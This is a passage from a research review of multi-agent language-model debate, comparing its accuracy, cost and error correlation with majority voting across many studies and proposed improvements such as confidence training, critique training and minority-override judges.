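| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
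| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective number of voters after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective number of voters after reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

Llama's overall accuracy gain of half a point is indistinguishable from zero. Debate raised its accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%.

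The accuracy figures cover only questions where the scoring program could read every answer. Over all questions, debate's gain would be about three points, but only because unreadable first answers count against the vote.

Batra and colleagues describe the vote and debate as matched in compute, but the vote used three responses per question and debate used twelve. Reflection is the fairer comparison on compute. Llama was the only model that did clearly better with debate than with reflection, and this was because revising its answers alone made it less accurate. The difference was inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma.

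Wrong unanimity, in which all three agents give the same incorrect answer, rose from 6.6% of questions under reflection to 9.8% under debate for Qwen, and from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama. The group was wrong no more often after debate than in the first vote, so the increase comes mainly from agents agreeing more often, whether right or wrong. But this agreement removes a useful warning of error, since no agent dissented on about nine in ten of the questions that Qwen's majority got wrong after debate (10.8% of all questions).

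### Which majorities change

When the first majority was wrong, debate usually entrenched the error. All three agents ended on that same wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

These figures also imply that debate corrected at most 24% of Qwen's wrong majorities. Since the net gain was 1.2 points, it must have corrected at least 10% of them and overturned no more than about 2% of the right ones. Qwen's first vote was right 88% of the time, so debate could improve on it only by correcting wrong majorities at more than 7.3 times the rate at which it overturned right ones. Qwen's debates met this condition mostly because they rarely overturned right majorities.

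Debates that began with a two-to-one split ended in unanimity 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as groups whose members revised alone. When these debates ended in unanimity, they settled on the initial majority's answer 76% of the time for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. If each group had adopted the first answer of a randomly chosen member, the figure would have been 67%. The initial majority therefore influenced the outcome, but fairly weakly, at least for Qwen and Llama.

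Qwen's and Gemma's groups adopted the initial majority answer almost equally often whether they ended right or wrong. Llama's groups adopted it 64% of the time when they ended right and 80% when they ended wrong. This suggests that Llama's debates corrected some errors, though the gains did not add up to a clear improvement.

When a debate ends in disagreement, the final vote can still produce the wrong answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, the vote overrode a correct minority in about one in four disagreements. A perfect rule for choosing between the majority and the minority would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

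Batra and colleagues also ran debates for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Among groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% under reflection. Between rounds 6 and 11, the debating agents wrote about eight million tokens, but the measured outcome moved by only half a point.

### Higher accuracy with higher correlation

On the questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were worth barely more than one independent voter after twelve rounds of debate, and roughly two after reflection. By the formula for the effective number of voters, the correlation between the agents' scores was between 0.30 and 0.49 in the first round of debate, 0.90 to 0.97 after debate, and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection.

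Agents can converge on right answers as well as wrong ones, so a rise in correlation doesn't mean the group has become less accurate.

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee a better vote either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the agents' scores fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

Correlation matters when agreement is used as a measure of confidence, because debate can make agreement much less informative while leaving accuracy about the same. Five separate answers from Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro were unanimous and wrong on 2.4% of questions, compared with 16.4% after five agents debated. The average gap between the group's apparent confidence and its actual accuracy grew from about 8 percentage points to 27.

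Hu and colleagues claim that debate improves accuracy and that it mitigates correlated errors. Batra and colleagues' results slightly support the first claim, but they count against the second if it means that debate makes the agents' mistakes less correlated. The second claim could instead mean that debate helps the group answer more trap questions correctly, but for that to be true, debate would have to overturn wrong majorities much more often than it did.

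### What changes an agent's answer

Batra and colleagues tested whether agents reason their way to a new answer after reading their peers. They made agents answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point in debate, compared with 22.3% under reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

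Much of the reasoning that agents write in a debate may therefore justify a choice they have already made, so the reasoning in a transcript is poor evidence of a fresh check. The agents may still have considered their peers' arguments, because they had read those responses before the interruption.

To test which part of a peer's response influences an agent most, the researchers removed either the reasoning or the final answer and measured the change in the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. For Qwen, a bare answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8 on average, reasoning without the final answer by 3.7, and a complete response by 7. On this measure, reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence for Qwen and 60% for Gemma. But reasoning often makes the answer obvious even when the final answer is removed, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

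These multipliers resemble the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule, but the agents also respond to things that aren't evidence. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without changing a word, the odds in its favour rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. The agents responded more sensibly to information about reliability. All three models gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its status, and less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description.

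### Comparisons at equal cost

A debate with three agents and three rounds produces nine responses, which could instead be nine votes. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 open models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. These are the average scores on 100 questions per task:

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
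| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on three tasks, but so did the vote. The only significant difference between debate and the vote was on common-sense questions, where the vote won by 2.3 points. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents read one another's responses.

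Two technical faults nearly changed these conclusions. In long debates, the transcript sometimes filled a model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, and left no room for an answer. The scoring program then marked the blank answers as wrong. Debate appeared to trail the vote by 1.8 points. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with larger windows, the difference was less than 0.1 points.

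The second fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, debate at first led the vote by 3.2 points. Ferreira and colleagues then found that a limit on thinking length was cutting off eight of the models, which hurt separate answers more than debates. With the limit raised, the vote led by 0.6 points. Differences of two or three points in other studies could have similar causes.

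Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting at the same total number of tokens, including those that agents read. On 250 MMLU-Pro questions, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% after debating, 1.5 points below the vote. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6.5-point loss to a 3.5-point gain for debate, so a modest advantage for debate is still possible.

The same experiment included a placebo debate, in which agents read responses to other questions. These agents scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below agents that read relevant responses. Most of the agents' score in the real debate apparently didn't depend on what their peers wrote about the question.

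Earlier studies mostly found similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the published results of nine, some of which tested multi-agent systems other than debate. In 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent system scored an average of 4.2 points lower and did not score higher in 74% of them. The average deficit was 5.1 points against repeated sampling without a matched budget and 1.2 points where the studies had matched some resource. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this collection can't show how common gains are in the whole literature.

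*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on nine benchmarks. For seven of them, the GPT-4o-mini results allow a comparison between five debate methods and a vote over repeated answers. In the published scores, debate led in only three of those 35 comparisons. On MMLU, Du and colleagues' form of debate scored 74.7%, against 82.1% for the vote.

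The prompts may explain part of that gap. Zhang and colleagues told the voters to think step by step, an instruction that by itself raised a single agent's MMLU score from 65.3% to 80.7%. The debating agents used the prompts that came with each debate method.

Results for small judges are also negative. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters that judge whether a solution is correct, given a reference answer. Debates of up to five rounds lowered accuracy in every configuration tested, whether the three agents were copies of one model or different models. The best single judge was right 89.6% of the time, and panels that voted added only 0.06 percentage points. At that accuracy, debate has to correct wrong majorities at almost nine times the rate at which it overturns right ones just to break even.

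*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate with voting in open models under the same computing limit, and its results are a little more favourable to debate. Debate beat voting slightly on average, but its many wins on individual questions were mostly offset by losses on others.

### Groups of different models

Different models can bring different knowledge to a debate, so they should gain more from it than copies of the same model would. Zhang and colleagues found that all the debate methods they considered improved when agents drew on several models instead of one. This shows that mixing models helps debate, but testing whether debate helps a mixed group also requires a vote among the same models.

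Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three models. Debate scored 1.04 points below a vote over nine answers from the same team (95% interval −1.61 to −0.52), and in a repetition with new questions it scored 0.93 points lower. When the researchers weighted votes by each model's accuracy, the vote's lead grew to 1.35 points.

But debate did beat a smaller vote that counted only the debaters' three first answers. In ten of these mixed teams, that vote was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% after one exchange. Further rounds added almost nothing. However, the comparison over all 80 teams suggests that six more independent answers would have done at least as well as debate.

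The agents in these experiments did correct one another. They changed 7.6% of all their answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the initial majorities that were wrong, and teams made up of copies of one model overturned 42.9%. These overturn rates are far higher than in Li and colleagues' debates or in Batra and colleagues'. One reason may be that Ferreira and colleagues broke ties by taking the first readable answer, so some of the "majorities" may have been three-way splits, which are easier to overturn.

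Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared debate with a vote on the same first answers, which gives debate three times as many responses. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and tested each group on three tasks:

| Task | Groups that gained from debate | Groups that lost | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 0 | 10 | −3.4 points |
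| MMLU | 3 | 7 | −3.4 |
| Grade-school word problems | 6 | 4 | +0.3 |

Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but some are large. Debate lowered the MMLU score of a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents from 40% to 28%, below the 34% that a single Mistral agent scored. With one agent from each of the three models, debate raised the score from 57.8% to 63.4%. The contrast between word problems and common-sense questions is consistent with debate working best when agents can check an answer. Wynn and colleagues also found that agents often abandoned correct answers in response to their peers' reasoning, so a stronger majority didn't reliably protect a group from a weaker member.

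### Where debate wins

Debate's clearest win over voting at an equal number of responses comes from *MADIAVE* (2025), which tested how well GPT-4o infers product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. With ten model calls each, debate between two agents scored 87.9% and a vote scored 86.7%, while a single answer scored 85.7%. Two-round debates with three, four or five agents scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, roughly level with the vote or below it.

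Two of debate's three wins over the vote in Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini results were on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The two debate methods scored 75.4% and 75.9%, compared with 74.0% for the vote. On a programming test, one multi-agent method scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for a single agent that reasoned step by step. The researchers did not run a vote on that test, so the result doesn't show that debate would have beaten one. Simple voting is a poor fit for this kind of task, though, because two correct programs may have no lines in common.

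Debate also did relatively well with strong teams in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, beating the vote by 0.44 points when all three models came from the most accurate group. Its largest lead with mixed models was 2.8 points on MMLU, in five-agent teams that included the weakest of four models twice. The study made dozens of comparisons, so a few such wins could occur by chance.

Three Qwen3.5 reasoning models scored 4 to 7 points higher on word problems after debate than in a nine-answer vote. But the vote also did worse than a single agent that could double-check its answer. Unfinished responses may have lowered the vote's score, or the models may have benefited from rechecking their work. In either case, the result would not show that the models needed to see one another's answers.

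Debate should be most likely to beat voting when each agent holds evidence that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents the same four clues, which favoured a wrong option. Six more clues favoured the right option, and each agent saw only two of these. An agent with all the clues chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When the clues were split, agents were right 18.2% of the time after debating, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost as many tokens.

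The debate beat the vote by a large margin, but guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The placebo debate scored 24.8%, so reading irrelevant responses helped these agents more than reading their peers' clues. All five agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of cases. The debate led some agents to abandon the misleading answer but did not get them to combine their evidence.

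None of these equal-cost comparisons uses the most capable current models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because frontier models already do so well on standard tests that there is little room for improvement. When a model's majority vote is right 95% of the time, debate must be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one just to break even, because there are so few wrong answers to correct. On harder questions, where the same model's vote is right 70% of the time, that ratio falls to 2.3. Debate could do better there, provided that stronger agents are also better at telling a peer's sound argument from a persuasive but wrong one.

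## What makes correct answers spread more than wrong ones?

When copies of one model debate, they tend to settle on the answer most of them started with. The debate moves toward the truth only if something makes correct answers more persuasive than wrong ones or gives them more weight. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and five methods from 2026 that use them reportedly beat majority voting, mostly by one to five points.

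### When a correct answer can be demonstrated

The oldest proposal comes from research on human groups. In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which one member can convince a group of the right answer. The group must agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right solution, and the member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to show it to them.

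Problems that meet these conditions are called demonstrable. Laughlin and Ellis argued that the more demonstrable a problem is, the fewer correct members a group needs to reach the right answer, and found that one was enough on mathematical problems. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". On less demonstrable tasks, such as vocabulary questions, a correct member usually needs another member's support.

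These patterns would make a large difference on the earlier test in which one question in five is a trap. For five agents, the results would be:

| Pattern | Correct agents needed | Ordinary questions | Trap questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 100.0% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| Truth wins with an ally | 2 | 100.0% | 26.3% | 85.2% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 80.5% |

If truth wins, adding agents also makes debate more accurate on traps, even though it makes a majority vote less accurate. Eleven debating agents would get 91% of the traps right. Debate would then correct many shared mistakes, as long as at least one agent avoids the misconception.

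A simple model gives the condition for this. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and a share p of them are right. When a right and a wrong agent meet, the wrong one switches with probability r and the right one with probability w. The share of right agents then changes on average by

p × (1 − p) × (r − w)

The share of agents with the right answer rises whenever r is greater than w, even if only 20% start out right. In a larger group, r must also stay above w when the right agent is outnumbered, which is much harder.

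Copies of a language model meet the first two of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions on most test questions, because they reason alike and read the same text. It is less certain that they meet the third, since Kawada and Kellis's models often adopted wrong answers they had rejected when asked only to check them.

*Minority Sentinel* provides an indirect test. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions, and the researchers trained a small program to judge from the debate records whether an outvoted agent was right. They measured the chance that the program rates a right minority above a wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.957 for grade-school word problems, but only 0.612 for common-sense questions and 0.581 for questions about what a pronoun refers to. In mathematics, a correct minority seems to argue in a recognisably different way from a wrong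 one. The evidence is thin, because only 76 of the word problems ended in a split and the minority was right on 16 of them.

Agents don't always act on that difference. *Learning from Self-Debate* counted how often five copies of Qwen3-4B-Base changed their answers after one exchange. On problems from the 2023 AMC, a mathematics competition, 8.5% of all answers went from wrong to right and 3.5% from right to wrong. On the harder 2024 AIME competition, the figures were 4.7% and 1.3%. On the easier MATH500 set, more answers went from right to wrong (7.5%) than from wrong to right (5.8%). The agents there abandoned only about 9% of their right answers and corrected about a third of their wrong ones, but they started with nearly five times as many right answers as wrong ones. These figures have no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone, so some of the corrections may have come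 from a second attempt rather than a peer's argument.

In one of the MATH500 debates, a mistake spread even though basic algebra was enough to check the answer. The agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. One agent gave only the coefficient of k, 2, as its final answer, and after two rounds other agents were doing the same. Wrong responses on MATH500 were about three times as long as correct ones at the start, and the researchers suspect that the long ones dominated what the agents read. If so, the length of an argument can influence agents more than its quality, even when the correct answer can be proved.

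### Confidence that tracks correctness

Agents can also say how sure they are. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* builds this into Choi and colleagues' tally, in which each answer an agent reads adds 1 to that answer's weight. In the new version, it adds the confidence of the agent who gave it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's new belief in the correct answer is

(old weight on the correct answer + confidence behind it) / (old total weight + total confidence)

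This is a weighted average of the agent's old belief and the share of all stated confidence that supports the correct answer. According to the proof, belief in the correct answer should rise if that share is on average higher than the old belief. For identical agents, this only requires that they be more confident on average when right than when wrong.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. If they state a confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.4 when wrong, their expected belief in the correct answer rises to about 0.655 after one exchange. Without the confidence scores, it would stay at 0.6.

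However, the proof wrongly treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the theorem can fail. For example, two agents might start with a weight of 0.5 on each of two answers. They always state a confidence of 0.5 when wrong, but when right they state 1.0 half the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages 0.55. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but expected belief in the correct answer falls from 50% to about 49%. A high-confidence answer also increases the total that its weight is divided by, so it doesn't make up for several low-confidence ones.

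The theorem does hold under a stronger condition. If the agents answer independently, belief in the right answer rises when right answers are more likely than wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence. The original condition is almost enough when the agents' starting weights are large.

If agents are more confident when wrong, the drift reverses. Suppose belief in the correct answer to a trap question starts at 0.2, and agents state a confidence of 0.8 when wrong and 0.4 when right. After one exchange, belief in the correct answer would fall to about 0.165. A misconception could easily have this effect, since agents who hold it have no reason to hesitate.

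Measuring calibration can miss this problem. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Suppose every agent is right on 90% of ordinary questions and 20% of traps, and always states a confidence of 0.9 on ordinary questions and 0.2 on traps, whatever it answers. The agents are perfectly calibrated, but on any one question they all state the same confidence, so the scores don't affect the direction of the debate. The theorem requires confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the same question.

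The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence. They first trained each model to match its confidence to its self-consistency, which is how often its repeated answers agree. This teaches a model to be confident in its misconceptions, because its answers agree on those too. They then rewarded the model for high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. The chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. These figures compare answers across questions, so they don't show how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

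In a second stage, the researchers trained the models to use one another's scores in a debate. At first the models learned to ignore their peers and print only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". This reward makes agents mention their peers but doesn't ensure that they consider them.

In a transcript from a trained model, the agents must give the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon. Two say full, each with a confidence of 3 out of 10, two say waning crescent, with 2 and 3, and one says third quarter, which is correct, with 2. A confidence-weighted tally would favour the full Moon by 6 to 5 to 2. But one of the agents that said full switches to third quarter, citing its peer's reasoning, and raises its confidence to 8. The correct answer spread here because of the argument, despite having the lowest total confidence.

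Five agents debated for five rounds, counting the first answers as a round. These are average scores over six benchmarks, covering word problems, common sense, sentence completion, general knowledge and two sets of science questions:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote, five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
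| Debate with diverse first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Diverse first answers, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Confidence training beat the vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Judging by the last two rows, the confidence reward itself seems to have added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, so most of Llama's gain probably came from the rest of the training.

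These debates used 25 responses per question, compared with five for the vote. The researchers didn't test a vote over 25 answers, or a vote among the trained models' first answers. The gain could therefore have come from correcting scattered mistakes that a larger vote would also have fixed.

### More varied first answers

Changing the agents' starting answers is simpler because it needs no training. The researchers draw ten answers instead of five, then keep a set of five with as many different answers as possible. This raised the chance that at least one agent starts out right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama, but it doesn't affect how agents later persuade one another.

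Those are large increases, but debate beat the vote by only 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. On general knowledge, debate scored about two points below the vote for both models.

The theorem behind the method assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. The paper's example is a group that succeeds if any one of its hypotheses is correct, which is "truth wins" again. Without that condition, variety can hurt as well as help, because it can bring in wrong answers as well as correct ones. On the trap questions, keeping five varied answers out of ten raises the chance that at least one agent starts out right from 67% to 89%, but on the ordinary questions it raises the chance that at least one starts out wrong from 41% to 65%.

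In the paper's data, the variety of first answers is only weakly correlated with the benefit of debate. Across 26,624 debates, the correlation was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, so variety explains less than 1% of the differences in benefit.

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 didn't produce more variety. Five Qwen samples contained an average of 1.45 distinct answers at 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. The model often gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

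Unlike a larger vote, this method can show a rare correct answer to agents who share a misconception, but some other mechanism is needed to make them accept it.

### Training models to criticise

*Learning from Self-Debate* tries to supply that mechanism by training. Its model adds a private critique to Choi and colleagues' tally. After reading its peers, an agent also assigns some weight of its own to the answers, based on its judgement of the arguments. Define the critique's advantage as

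δ = critique weight on the correct answer − (total critique weight × old belief)

A positive δ means that the critique favours the correct answer more strongly than the agent already did. Under the same conditions that make ordinary debate neutral,

expected new belief = old belief + δ / (old total weight + weight added this round)

Suppose an agent has weights of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one, reads five answers, and has a critique weight of 2. If it puts 80% of the critique weight on the correct answer, δ is 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. The total weight grows from 5 to 12, so expected belief in the correct answer rises by 0.4/12, or about 3.3 percentage points. Each later round adds another 7 to the total, so the same δ adds only 2.1 points in the second round and 1.5 in the third. The formula also implies that reading more peers dilutes the critique. With twenty peers instead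 of five, the first round would add 1.5 points.

As these gains shrink, the agents also become more alike, which reduces the benefit of the final vote. Suppose five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, and their majority vote is right 68% of the time. One round of debate raises each agent's accuracy to 66% and leaves them nearly independent, so the vote's accuracy rises to 78%. Later rounds raise each agent to 70% but make them agree completely, so the vote's accuracy falls to 70% even though every agent has improved.

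The researchers observed this rise and fall on three of their four benchmarks. Their mathematics makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. Their upper limit on the probability that the vote is wrong rises as correlation grows, but for small groups the limit is too high to be useful. For five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, it is 10, and no probability can exceed 1.

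To train the critique, the researchers have a model solve mathematics problems several times each and keep the problems it gets right only some of the time. They then show it two of its own solutions to a problem and reward it for a correct final answer. In the more successful version, one solution reaches the model's most common answer and the other reaches its second most common. This is a sensible way to address shared misconceptions, because the correct answer to a trap question may well be the second most common one.

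They compared this with ordinary training on the same problems. The debates had five agents and one exchange, and these are averages over MATH500, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, vote over five answers | 32.8% | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary training, debate | 33.6% | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| Debate training, vote over five answers | 34.1% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
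| Debate training, debate | 35.8% | 57.7% | 61.6% |
| Debate training, larger vote | 37.4% | 60.2% | 65.0% |

After debate training, debate beat the five-answer vote by 1.7 to 4.9 points. The models also learned to revise their answers more productively. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that changed from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, while the share that changed from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

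The last row comes from a separate test in which the same models voted over 32 answers, or four on MATH500. This vote beat debate for all three models, but the comparison is uneven because debate used only ten responses and the two tests used different prompts. A vote over ten answers would probably score between the two votes in the table. Still, the result suggests that many of the mistakes debate corrected were scattered, since voting doesn't correct shared ones.

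The benefit also depended on the subject. On common-sense questions, sentence completion, human preferences and medicine, models trained on mathematics scored 73.6% with majority voting and 73.8% after debate. Such a small gain would be expected if debate works mainly by demonstration, although training on those subjects might have helped.

### Deciding when to overrule the first answer

The remaining methods leave most answers alone and intervene only where they detect a likely mistake. Yoa and colleagues' system, LASE, accepts the lead agent's solution if that agent gives every token of the final answer a high probability. If not, another agent argues against the solution and the lead agent revises it. If the lead agent is still unsure, a third agent offers hints, and finally a fourth acts as an expert adviser. All of them are the same model with different instructions.

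LASE improves on a single agent if the helpers correct more of the doubtful answers than they spoil. GPT-4.1-mini scored 74.2% on MATH-500 with LASE and 73.0% alone. At a setting that gave the same 74.2%, the helpers reviewed answers to about 23% of the questions, for a net gain of about one correct answer for every twenty they reviewed.

Yoa and colleagues also compared LASE with a vote over seven answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASE scored 0 to 2.2 points higher and used about a fifth as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond it scored 65.2%, against 62.7% for the vote, which is about five more questions correct. A vote over five runs of LASE with Gemini scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with 5,400 tokens per question, while the ordinary vote scored 86.4% with 5,200. This is one of the few gains made with a similar number of tokens, but it amounts to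 only eight questions out of 500.

The scoring may have affected some of these results. GPT-4.1-mini did better on a set of only the hardest problems (79.8%) than on MATH-500, which includes easy ones. A possible reason is that the leader's instructions required a plain number as the answer, while many MATH-500 answers are expressions.

LASE is poorly suited to correcting shared misconceptions because models often give the resulting wrong answers with high confidence. On MATH-500, 14.5% of answers in which every token had a probability of at least 99% were wrong, and LASE never reviews such answers. Yoa and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade for less computation. When they forced a debate on these answers, the helpers often shared the misconception and endorsed the mistake.

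*Minority Sentinel* has three agents debate for two rounds. When their votes split, a program decides whether to replace the majority's answer with the minority's. The minority is right in only about a quarter of these splits, so the program has to be selective. It overruled the majority in 48 of 686 cases, 39 of which the paper counts as successes, and this raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o made the decision from the same debates, it correctly switched to the minority's answer 70 times but made 94 harmful or useless changes. By the same count, accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

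The program uses 22 features of a debate, such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. Eight come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, which adds to the cost. Without those eight, the gain was still 1.43 points. The headline figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose a separate decision threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. With the best single threshold across datasets, the gain was 1.08 points.

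Eleven of the 39 successes came from grade-school word problems, on which the majority was right only 70.8% of the time. That is oddly low, since Gemini 2.0 Flash alone scored 88.4% on variations of the same kind of problem in Yoa and colleagues' tests. The sample may have been unusually difficult, or some of the corrections may have been only to formatting.

AgentAuditor, a method by Yang and colleagues, breaks each agent's solution into steps and merges similar steps into a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branching point, a judge model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the sounder branch. The researchers trained the judge on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying numbers of supporters, so that it couldn't rely on popularity.

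AgentAuditor beat the majority vote by an average of 3.2 points across four ways of organising the agents, in tests on word problems, harder mathematics and general knowledge. Judges that read the full solutions did no better than the vote. On word problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65% of the time. When the majority was right, it kept the majority's answer 97% of the time. On AMC problems, the figures were 82% and 92%, but these seem to come from only about a dozen questions of each kind.

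AgentAuditor used about 970 tokens per question in addition to the agents' own responses, while counting votes uses no extra tokens. Its gains were also smaller with better models. On word problems, the improvement after a debate was 3.7 points for a small Llama model and 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 93.6%. Yang and colleagues didn't compare AgentAuditor with a larger vote.

Both methods can correct some mistakes that adding more voters would reinforce, because they can select an answer that only a minority of agents gave. An outside judge, trained on questions with known answers, makes better use of what the agents have already written, but the agents don't become more accurate.

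They also need at least one agent to be right. On 15.7% of the questions in *Minority Sentinel*, no agent ended the debate with the correct answer, so even a perfect judge of split votes could not have found it.
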